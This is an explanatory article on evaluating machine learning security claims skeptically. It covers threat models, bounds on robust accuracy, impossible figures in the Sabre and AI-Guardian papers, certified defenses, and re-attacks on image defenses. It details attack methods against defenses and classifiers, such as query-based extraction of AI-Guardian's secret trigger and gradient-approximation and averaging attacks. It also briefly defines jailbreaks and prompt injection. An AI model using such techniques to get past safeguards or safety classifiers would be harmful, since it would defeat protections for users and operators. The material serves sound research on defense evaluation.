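# Reading and Writing Machine Learning Security Papers Skeptically, and Why Laboratory Results Often Fail in Deployment

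## What a machine learning security paper claims

Machine learning security, or adversarial machine learning, is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail and how to stop them. Machine learning systems, such as spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots, are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research on attacking these systems goes back about two decades. It grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence.

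Most papers in the field claim either an attack, meaning a way to make some system fail, or a defense, meaning a system that withstands attempts to make it fail. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), other researchers quickly show that most proposed defenses are incorrect. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since it turned to large language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind chatbots).

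### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard vocabulary for the field. Six kinds of attack it defines are relevant here.

- Altered inputs, which the literature calls evasion attacks or adversarial examples. The attacker changes an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, for instance by marking a stop sign so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.
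- Poisoned training data. The attacker adds or changes training examples, so that the model comes out wrong in a way that suits the attacker. In a backdoor attack the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.
- Membership inference. The attacker works out whether a given record was in a model's training data, which is a breach of privacy if, say, all the records came from patients of one clinic.
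- Model theft, also called model extraction. The attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to build a copy or recover its parameters.
- Jailbreaks. A user finds an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer forbids.
- Prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in data that a language model processes, such as an email or a web page, and those instructions turn the model against its user's task. The victim here is the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

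### The threat model

No system withstands every attack, so a security claim needs a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers call this statement the threat model.

In an attack on a spam filter, the spammer's goal is to get spam into the inbox. Sending an ordinary letter to the spam folder is also a misclassification, but it doesn't help the spammer, so it isn't part of the goal. The spammer's knowledge can vary. A spammer with a full copy of the filter, including its parameters, has white-box access, while one who can only send messages to a test account and see where they land has black-box access. There are levels in between, such as a test account that also shows the filter's numerical spam score. The spammer's abilities might include rewording a message, as long as it keeps the link and the sales pitch, and sending a thousand test messages a day, but not changing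 the filter's training data. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adds a fourth element, the attacker's strategy, which is how the attacker uses the knowledge and abilities to reach the goal.

A threat model often limits the attacker with a single number, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change to an input that it allows. In image research, a common budget lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A small budget is meant to keep the right answer the same, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel shifts by 8. Limiting the number of changed words or bytes makes less sense for spam or malicious software, because the attacker only needs the message to still sell or the program to still do its damage.

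Realism aside, Carlini and colleagues argue for threat models because nobody can test a security claim without one. Suppose the filter's designers write only that it is "robust". A critic could replace the whole spam message with a birthday greeting, watch it reach the inbox, and declare the filter broken, even though the greeting isn't spam. Or the designers could dismiss every successful evasion as something they never meant to cover, and then no experiment could count against their claim.

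### Two ways of counting

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack reaches its goal. The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a spammer has 100 messages that the filter catches, and tries 50 rewordings of each. Of the 5,000 attempts, 200 reach the inbox, including at least one version of 80 of the original messages. The success rate is 4 percent by attempts and 80 percent by targets. The rate by targets matters to a spammer who needs each message to get through once, while a provider estimating how much of the traffic gets past the filter may be more interested in the rate by attempts.

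Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within the stated limits. In the example, the filter classified all 100 messages correctly before the rewording and 20 after it, so its robust accuracy on these messages is at most 20 percent. It could be lower, because a 51st rewording might get another message through.

### One example against all of them

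The simplest attack claim is that a failure exists. One spam message that reaches the inbox proves it, and anyone can check by sending the message again. A defense claim covers every input the threat model permits, including those nobody has thought of yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

Ordinary testing is weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost always look perfect. But an attacker searches for the failure instead of drawing inputs at random, and may find it in minutes.

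The same point has a short mathematical form. Let $f$ be the model, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test inputs with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $A(x_i)$ be the set of all altered versions of $x_i$ that the threat model permits. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then robust accuracy on the test set is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

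The minimum is 1 if the model is right on every permitted version of the input in $A(x_i)$, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can usually compute that minimum, because $A(x_i)$ is far too large to search in full. Researchers instead run some particular attack $a$, which takes each $x_i$ and returns one permitted version $a(x_i)$, and they report the accuracy on those:

$$R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i].$$

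Since $a(x_i)$ is in $A(x_i)$, the value at $a(x_i)$ is at least the minimum over the set. This holds for each input and therefore for the average, so $R \le R_a$ for every attack $a$. The reported figure is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, provided the researchers combine the results input by input. Suppose two attacks each make a classifier fail on 30 images out of 100, and no image is in both groups. A table with one row per attack shows 70 percent accuracy in both rows, but an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image reduces accuracy to 40 percent.

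Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast robustness figures with ordinary test accuracy. Accuracy on fresh, unaltered test data is an unbiased estimate, so it may be too high or too low by chance, and more data brings it closer to the truth. A robustness figure from a particular attack errs only in the defense's favour, and a larger test set does not fix that. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. One common source of it is gradient masking, in which a defense makes the model's gradients (the slopes that an attack follows towards an error) useless without removing the errors.

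Two of their results show why reported numbers cannot be used even to rank defenses. Both defenses were tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps. In the original style of evaluation, PixelDefend scored 75 percent and adversarial training 47 percent, so PixelDefend looked clearly better. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell below 10 percent, while Uesato and colleagues could say only that adversarial training was below 47 percent. A reader could not have told from the two original scores that PixelDefend's was far more inflated.

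Mathematical proofs can supply the missing lower bound on robust accuracy. For some models, researchers can prove that no permitted change to a given input causes an error, and the share of inputs with such a proof is the lower bound. Each proof covers only a specific input and does not extend to new ones. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best defenses without proofs had far higher estimated robustness than any with proofs, but those estimates may be too high for the reasons above.

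The upper-bound argument holds only if each altered input is within the permitted set and each counted failure is really a failure. Both conditions are simple to check for images but not for language models. Rando and colleagues observe that jailbreak research has no natural limit on the input, since a model should not give out harmful content whatever it is sent, so the permitted set is all possible text. That includes trivial cases such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed. Deciding whether an attack succeeded requires a grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model. Rando and colleagues report that many automatic graders count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless. A lenient grader inflates the attack success rate, so it is no longer a valid bound. A single example still proves that an attack works,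 but only if people agree that it counts, so the attacker's side of the asymmetry is weaker here than it was for spam.

### Why the attacker knows the defense

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This principle comes from military ciphers. Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a cipher system that an army could use over a long period. The second was that the system should need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant secrecy about the tables, codebooks and devices, which many people would have to carry and the enemy might capture in any battle. The key stayed secret, but users had to be able to memorise it and change it at will.

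The distinction between system and key applies quite well to machine learning. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Random numbers that the defender draws anew for each input meet this standard, as long as the attacker is allowed to know how they are drawn. A fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtraction.

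Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, extend the assumption to computing power. They want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break, so they do not count a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. They also ask for an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or tunes with knowledge of the defense.

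Apruzzese and colleagues note that most attackers cannot observe the models inside commercial products, and sometimes cannot even reach them, so an attacker with full knowledge may not exist in practice. This is a fair objection to assuming such an attacker, but it does little to weaken a defense claim. A defense that holds against someone with full knowledge also holds against someone with less, while the reverse does not follow. The objection matters more for an attack claim, because an attack that needs a full copy of the model proves that the weakness exists but leaves open whether anyone outside the laboratory could use it. A reader should therefore welcome the assumption of full knowledge in a defense paper and examine it more closely in an attack paper.

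### Whose failure to break it?

Even when a defense paper uses the right threat model, the person who attacks the defense is usually the person who built it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the problem with this in his newsletter, writing that anyone, including the best cryptographers, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break" (Schneier, 1998). It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), he applied the remark to security systems in general and explained that people treat their own failure to break what they built as evidence that it is unbreakable.

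In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client who wanted to design his own encryption algorithm. The client had no experience of analysing other people's algorithms, and said he was a designer. Schneier's firm broke the algorithm in a day. The client repaired it and sent it back, and the firm broke the second version in two days.

In the notation above, the designer's own attempts are one choice of $a$, and probably a weak one. Two habits follow from this. Adversarial reading means looking for ways a paper's claim could be false. For a defense, Uesato and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to ask whether the evaluation would have found inputs that make the model fail if they existed. Skeptical writing means doing the same to one's own claim before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who have finished a defense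 to switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work.

### Wrong, or right and of little use

A claim can fail in two ways, which call for different evidence. The first is that it can be wrong even under the laboratory conditions the researchers set. If they reported 99 percent robust accuracy and someone else reduces it to 80 percent under the same threat model, then in the words of Carlini and colleagues "the original result is wrong", and later papers should cite the 80 percent figure. Researchers can find such errors by rerunning the experiment with a better attack, a fairer comparison or a stricter grader.

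A result can also be correct in the setting where the researchers obtained it but fail to carry over to a deployed system. Carlini and colleagues strictly separate this problem from a false claim. If researchers claim that a defense withstands one type of small change and a critic beats it with another type, the critic has learned something about the defense's usefulness but has not refuted the claim.

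Spam filtering shows how much a paper's assumptions can differ from a deployed system. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most papers on evading spam detectors assume a single classifier that examines the content, blocks or allows it, and lets the sender see the decision immediately. They contrast this with Facebook's anti-spam system, which they class as "invisible", meaning that an ordinary user may never learn whether anything happened, when, or why. An attack that relies on the filter's decisions to improve a message step by step would have no feedback to use there. In other systems, the input may never reach the model. Network intrusion detectors commonly send traffic that matches a known attack down a separate path that uses no machine learning. An experiment on the classifier alone can therefore be sound without establishing whether the whole system would fail.

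Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed commercial language models without announcing it. When a jailbreak from last spring no longer works, the original measurement may have been faulty, or the company may have since patched the model, and an outsider often can't find out which.

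## What can be checked by reasoning alone

Some results in security papers are impossible, and a reader can find this out without running any code. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) went through the figures in two papers on defenses against altered images to teach readers how to catch errors that the reviewers had missed. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted one of the papers in 2023 and the other in 2024.

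### The solid grey picture

The paper on the 2024 defense, Sabre, reports tests on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). MNIST papers typically use a perturbation budget of 0.3 per pixel, which leaves the digit readable because a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7. The Sabre paper also reports results for larger budgets, including an accuracy of over 60 percent at 0.5.

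No pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey square. The classifier then receives the same picture whatever the original digit was, and any answer it gives will be right about one time in ten. Robust accuracy against this attacker is therefore at most about 10 percent, regardless of the model or how it was trained. Carlini and colleagues made this observation in their 2019 guidance.

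The grey square is one choice of the attack $a$ from the previous section, so $R$ can't be higher than the accuracy under it. The calculation assumes that the ten digits are equally common in the test set. If they aren't, the upper bound is the share of the most common digit. A defense that answers at random does no better, because a random guess is also right one time in ten on average.

If Sabre measured its 60 percent correctly, it used an attack weaker than one that ignores the model. The grey square can't refute a claim about a budget of 0.3, because black pixels can't reach 0.5 there. But if an attack performs this badly at a budget of 0.5, its failures at smaller budgets are poor evidence that the defense works.

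### More accurate under attack

In another test, Sabre reports 83 percent accuracy without an attack and 94 percent under attack. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, which here is 83 percent.

The authors replied that their defense removes noise from its inputs and that this had raised its accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that returns the input unchanged would be stronger than the ones they had used, and that is obviously a weak attack. The authors may well have been right about the noise, but the 94 percent is still not a sound measure of robust accuracy, which depends on the worst permitted input for the model. Their attacks had found inputs on which the model was more accurate than on the originals.

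### A budget larger than the scale

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) trains a model to give shuffled labels when an image contains a secret trigger, which is a fixed pattern pasted over certain pixels. A 3 with the trigger might be labeled a 7. The defender pastes the trigger onto every incoming image and unshuffles the model's answer. Changes that an attacker designed against the model without the trigger should fail. Zhu and colleagues reported that the defense cut the success rate of altered images from 97.3 to 3.2 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.9 percent.

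One figure from Zhu and colleagues showed attackers succeeding about 30 percent of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, gives the limit as 2.0, which doesn't affect the argument.) No pixel on this scale can change by more than 1, so any limit of 1 or more lets the attacker replace the image with any other. To get the answer 7 for a picture of a 3, the attacker can send a picture of a 7. This fails only if the classifier can't recognise an ordinary 7, and Zhu and colleagues said that their classifier had lost almost none of its ordinary accuracy. The attack should therefore succeed far more than 30 percent of the time.

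They also claimed that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90 percent of an image would succeed less than 15 percent of the time. Carlini's 2024 post calls this impossible, while his 2023 paper calls it exceptionally unlikely, because the model would have to classify images while ignoring the centre. The 2023 wording is right because the claim doesn't contradict itself, as the 30 percent figure does. It is still very hard to believe, since almost all MNIST digits lie entirely in the centre.

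A larger budget cannot hurt the attacker, since every image permitted at a budget of 0.75 is also permitted at 1.0. Yet Zhu and colleagues reported that one attack succeeded 20 percent of the time at 0.75 and less than 10 percent at 1.0. An attacker at 1.0 could have reused the successful images from 0.75, so the true success rate at 1.0 is at least 20 percent.

Similar limits exist for other measures of change. Many papers use the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker allowed to change images by a distance of up to 9 could therefore turn more than half of the digits into genuine pictures of some other digit, so a high robust accuracy at that distance is not credible either.

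### How the two defenses broke

These arguments show that a better attack must exist, but finding it requires working with code. For Sabre, Carlini only had to remove one function call from Sabre's code, which had been giving the attack useless gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 0 percent.

By Carlini's account, the authors responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version containing a component that their paper had never described. They said they had left it out for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defense is secure only with the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component isn't necessary, the defense is insecure. He then changed one line of the new version, adding the function call he had removed from the old one. In his paper on the attack, Carlini (2024) reports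 that this brought robust accuracy below the baseline. A third version followed in late May 2024 with a patch of about 300 lines, and commenting out a single line during the attack brought accuracy to 0 percent again.

AI-Guardian depended on its secret, and Carlini recovered it by sending queries. The defender overwrites the pixels under the trigger, so changing them has no effect on the output. Carlini located them by changing one pixel at a time and noting which changes left the output exactly the same, which takes 785 queries for a 28 by 28 pixel image. To find the shuffled order of the labels, he tested how easily a small change could push the public model from each digit to each other digit, since training had made one wrong answer much easier to reach than the rest. Finally, he adjusted a guess at the trigger's pattern until his own copy gave the same outputs as the defended model.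 In tests on 100 models, the method recovered every part of the secret. On the models that Zhu and colleagues had released, the resulting attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 92 percent of the time at a budget of 0.25 and reduced accuracy to 0 percent.

Carlini had the language model GPT-4 write all the attack code from his instructions, though he thought he could have written it faster himself. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed AI-Guardian, acknowledged that the attack works. A careful reader could have suspected this weakness too. The paper lists the need to keep the trigger secure among its limitations, but according to Carlini, Zhu and colleagues never tried to extract the trigger through queries.

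### Base rates, repeated tries and small samples

Most misleading figures are correct but don't mean what a reader is likely to think they mean. Three short calculations help with many of these cases.

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless inputs. Suppose also that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99, and 999,900 harmless inputs, of which it flags 9,999. The share of alarms that are real attacks is

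$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1 percent. On a test set that is half attacks, 99 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right. A better detection rate hardly helps, because even a perfect one adds a single attack to the 99. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that both error rates are the same in real traffic as in the test and that attacks are as rare as stated. If one input in ten were an attack, about 92 percent of the alarms would be right. Even when attacks are rare, the detector may be useful, because an alarm raises the chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That is valuable if a second check takes little effort, but unacceptable if every alarm locks out a customer.

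The same arithmetic applies to a defense that makes a model slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs. If the figures that Zhu and colleagues gave for AI-Guardian are right, and one input in 10,000 is again an attack, then among a million inputs the defense would stop about 94 attacks and add about 9,000 errors on harmless images. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about 96 times as much damage as an ordinary error.

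Repetition matters because attackers rarely have to stop after one failure. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If an attack succeeds on 1 percent of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is over 99 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the true chance may be lower or higher. A 1 percent success rate might mean that the attack always works on one target in 100 and never on the other 99, in which case 100 tries against the same target are no better than one. Or the attacker may learn from each failure and do better than this calculation predicts. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attack commercial AI models that read images. They regard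 their measured success rates as lower bounds because an attacker can test variants of an altered image in private until one works.

A small number of trials cannot show that an attack almost never works, even if every trial fails. Suppose an attack fails in all 300 independent trials. If its true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. In general, zero successes in $n$ trials allow a rate of up to roughly $3/n$, so excluding a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

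A paper could therefore truthfully report no successful attack in 300 trials even if an attacker with 100 independent tries had a 63 percent chance of getting through. The same limit applies to false alarms. A test on 1,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms is compatible with a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about 97 percent of alarms would be false at that rate. These figures assume that the trials resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

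### What a proof of robustness covers

A mathematical proof can rule out every attack in the permitted set, which no number of trials can do. Randomized smoothing is one of the simplest ways to produce such a proof, and it works with a classifier of any size or design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from an ordinary classifier $f$, called the base classifier. To classify an image $x$, the method adds random noise to every pixel, runs $f$ on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, which the designer chooses.

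Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer under this noise, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same answer for every image whose Euclidean distance from $x$ is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $R$ now stands for the radius of the guarantee. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64.

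The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the image by a distance $d$ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d$. If $d is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probability of each answer can't change much. Cohen and colleagues find the base classifier that would lose the most from the move, and its probability of giving the original answer falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. This is above one half, so the original answer still wins, as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

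Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The guarantee can therefore be wrong, with a small probability that they set in advance. Sampling also limits the radius they can certify, for the same reason that 300 failed attacks don't prove a success rate of zero. Even if $f$ gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can be 99.9 percent confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this limits the radius to about 1.2.

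The guarantee does not extend beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues show that their formula is the best possible without more knowledge of $f$, because for any larger change, some base classifier with the same probabilities would give a different smoothed answer. The actual classifier may still resist that change, but the proof can't establish that it does.

The radius is also smaller than it may sound. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Changing every value by that much moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 1.7 and a larger ImageNet photograph about 12. Rotating a picture slightly can also move it much further than the radius without changing the right answer.

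The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a company that runs only the base classifier to save computing time doesn't have it. The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a proof at the stated radius.

### What certified defenses achieve

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 19 percent at 2.0. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 percent on ImageNet at 1.5 and 24.8 percent at 2.0, with 72.3 percent accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 it reports 44.3 percent at 0.75, with 85.4 percent accuracy on unaltered images. Methods that use diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images,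 do better on ImageNet than a method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), but they take 9 to 12 times as long to run.

Other methods avoid sampling, so their guarantees are free of sampling error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output changes by at most a known constant $K$ times the change in the input. If a two-class classifier chooses the class by the sign of its score $f(x)$, no input change smaller than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the answer. Multiplying the limits for each layer usually gives a $K$ so large that the guaranteed radius, $|f(x)|/K$, is too small to be useful, so they design the layers to keep $K$ small. They scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved on earlier networks of this type by up to 8 percentage points on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

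Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train networks with a method that tracks the range of possible values through every layer when each pixel can change by up to a set budget. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change can cause an error. They certify 93.98 percent of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they certify 65.08 percent at a budget of 2/255 but only 35.84 percent at 8/255, where a different design, SortNet, reaches 40.39 percent.

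Certified accuracy can be high for handwritten digits, but at the perturbation size usually tested on small colour photographs, most images still have no proof of robustness. These guarantees also apply only to the classifiers the researchers built, not to the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Those attacks used basic techniques known for over a decade, and their success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent across six models, in tests that included misidentifying people and getting past content filters.

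### Passing these checks

A contradiction in the reported numbers is enough to reject a claim, but finding none is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defenses would probably pass every check on their own list, and that some of the strongest defenses don't pass them all. PixelDefend originally reported 75 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, well above anything researchers can certify today. Arithmetic can't rule that figure out, because changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps isn't enough to turn every image into the same grey square. It took stronger attacks to show that the figure was far too high.

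## Image defenses attacked again by other researchers

In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-attacked 32 published defenses and beat 30 of them at least partly. Nicholas Carlini took part in all three, so the groups were not independent. But the researchers released their code each time. The 2020 group also contacted the designers of the thirteen defenses it attacked, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

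### Ten detectors

By 2017, many attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, so researchers began trying to detect and reject these images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to take this approach. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

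Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack, even though the attacker was unaware of the detector and should have been the easiest kind to stop. One detector, which examines the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99 percent of images altered with two older attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and raised a false alarm on 28 percent of ordinary images.

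Carlini and Wagner beat all ten detectors when they had full knowledge of them. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as the MNIST digits. One detector added an eleventh class, "altered", to the ten digits and trained the network to put altered images there. It caught 98.5 percent of the images from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could treat the eleventh class as one more answer to avoid, and this attack succeeded every time while increasing the average change to the image by only about 10 percent. Even an attacker who had to develop the attack on a copy trained on different data succeeded 98 percent of the time.

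Carlini and Wagner also examined why one detector had seemed to work. Its designers had found a clear statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits, which came from the edges of the pictures, where MNIST pixels are almost always exactly black and the attacks had made them very slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks failed at first. It targeted a detector that runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers vary too much. The attack took this into account, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the images because the attack's objective was badly scaled, so they had to construct a different one. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack.

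### How rounding hides errors

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a slope. The attacker chooses a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the model gets image $x$ with correct answer $y$ wrong. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent, the most common attack of this kind, repeats the step

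$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the perturbation budget.

Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it, hoping to wipe out small changes. Pixel values of 0.34 and 0.345 both become 0.3, so the slope of the rounding at 0.34 is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at boundaries such as 0.35, where the rounded value jumps and the slope doesn't exist. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole system is the classifier's slope times the rounding's slope, so it is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so $x_{i+1} = x_i$, and the attack returns the original image however many steps it takes. A researcher who ran only this attack would conclude that the defense works perfectly.

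The errors are still there, though. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can raise the pixel from 0.34 to 0.371, which rounds to 0.4. The classifier's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget. Rounding does protect some pixels, such as one at 0.30, which is too far from a rounding boundary to cross it. But if pixel values are spread evenly, about 62 percent are close enough to cross one.

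Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this that they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real defense, including the rounding, to get the model's output. When it computes the slope, it pretends that the rounding returned its input unchanged. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the rounding, then

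$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\ \text{ at }\ z = g(x).$$

This approximation is roughly right because rounding changes a value by at most 0.05. The pixel at 0.34 now rises slightly with each step until it passes 0.35, when its rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4 and the classifier's input changes. The attacker uses the approximation only to search for an image, then sends that image through the real defense, so a wrong answer at that point is an error in the defended classifier.

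Randomness can hide the slope too. If a defender shifts or resizes each image at random, the slope for one random draw may be useless for the next. The remedy is to average the slope over many draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$ at every step and follow

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)),$$

which leads towards an image that fools the model under most draws. This technique is known as Expectation over Transformation.

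An attacker can also use averaging against a defense that has no randomness by adding random noise to the input. If the attacker nudges the earlier pixel at 0.34 by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction before rounding, it rounds to 0.4 in 40 percent of cases and to 0.3 in the rest, for an average of 0.34. A pixel that starts at 0.345 averages 0.345, so the average rises smoothly even though each rounded value jumps. The attacker has to compare outputs to find this slope, because the computed gradient is still zero at almost every nudged point.

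### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. (One proposed a detection method that its designers did not intend as a defense.) Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model. Nine is a small sample, but it includes every eligible paper from a leading conference, so the failure rate is more informative than it would be if the researchers had picked likely failures.

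Thermometer encoding is a defense that closely resembles the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with smooth ramps when computing the slope, and accuracy fell to 0 percent at that budget and 1 percent at about half of it.

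Another defense resized each image at random and added a border of random width. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8 percent, and they called an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to 0 percent, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all 10 of 10 trials.

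PixelDefend hides the slope in a third way. It uses a generative model to move each image towards a more typical one, which takes so many computing steps that the slope vanishes when calculated back through them. Its designers had dismissed an attack through the whole system for this reason and because of the amount of computing it would need. Athalye and colleagues used the same approximation as for rounding and reduced accuracy to 9 percent. Their attack on Defense-GAN, a similar defense tested on MNIST, worked on only 45 percent of images. They also found altered images that would defeat an ideal version of Defense-GAN, but the real version was too imprecise to leave those images intact.

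Gradient masking often leaves signs in the reported numbers. The designers of thermometer encoding had combined it with adversarial training, which the next part explains, and reported 80 percent accuracy against a white-box attack. They also reported 67 percent against images that an attacker had prepared on a different model. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so the true accuracy was at most 67 percent. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs:

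- A single step along the gradient works better than many steps.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget hardly helps the attacker.
- An attacker with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.

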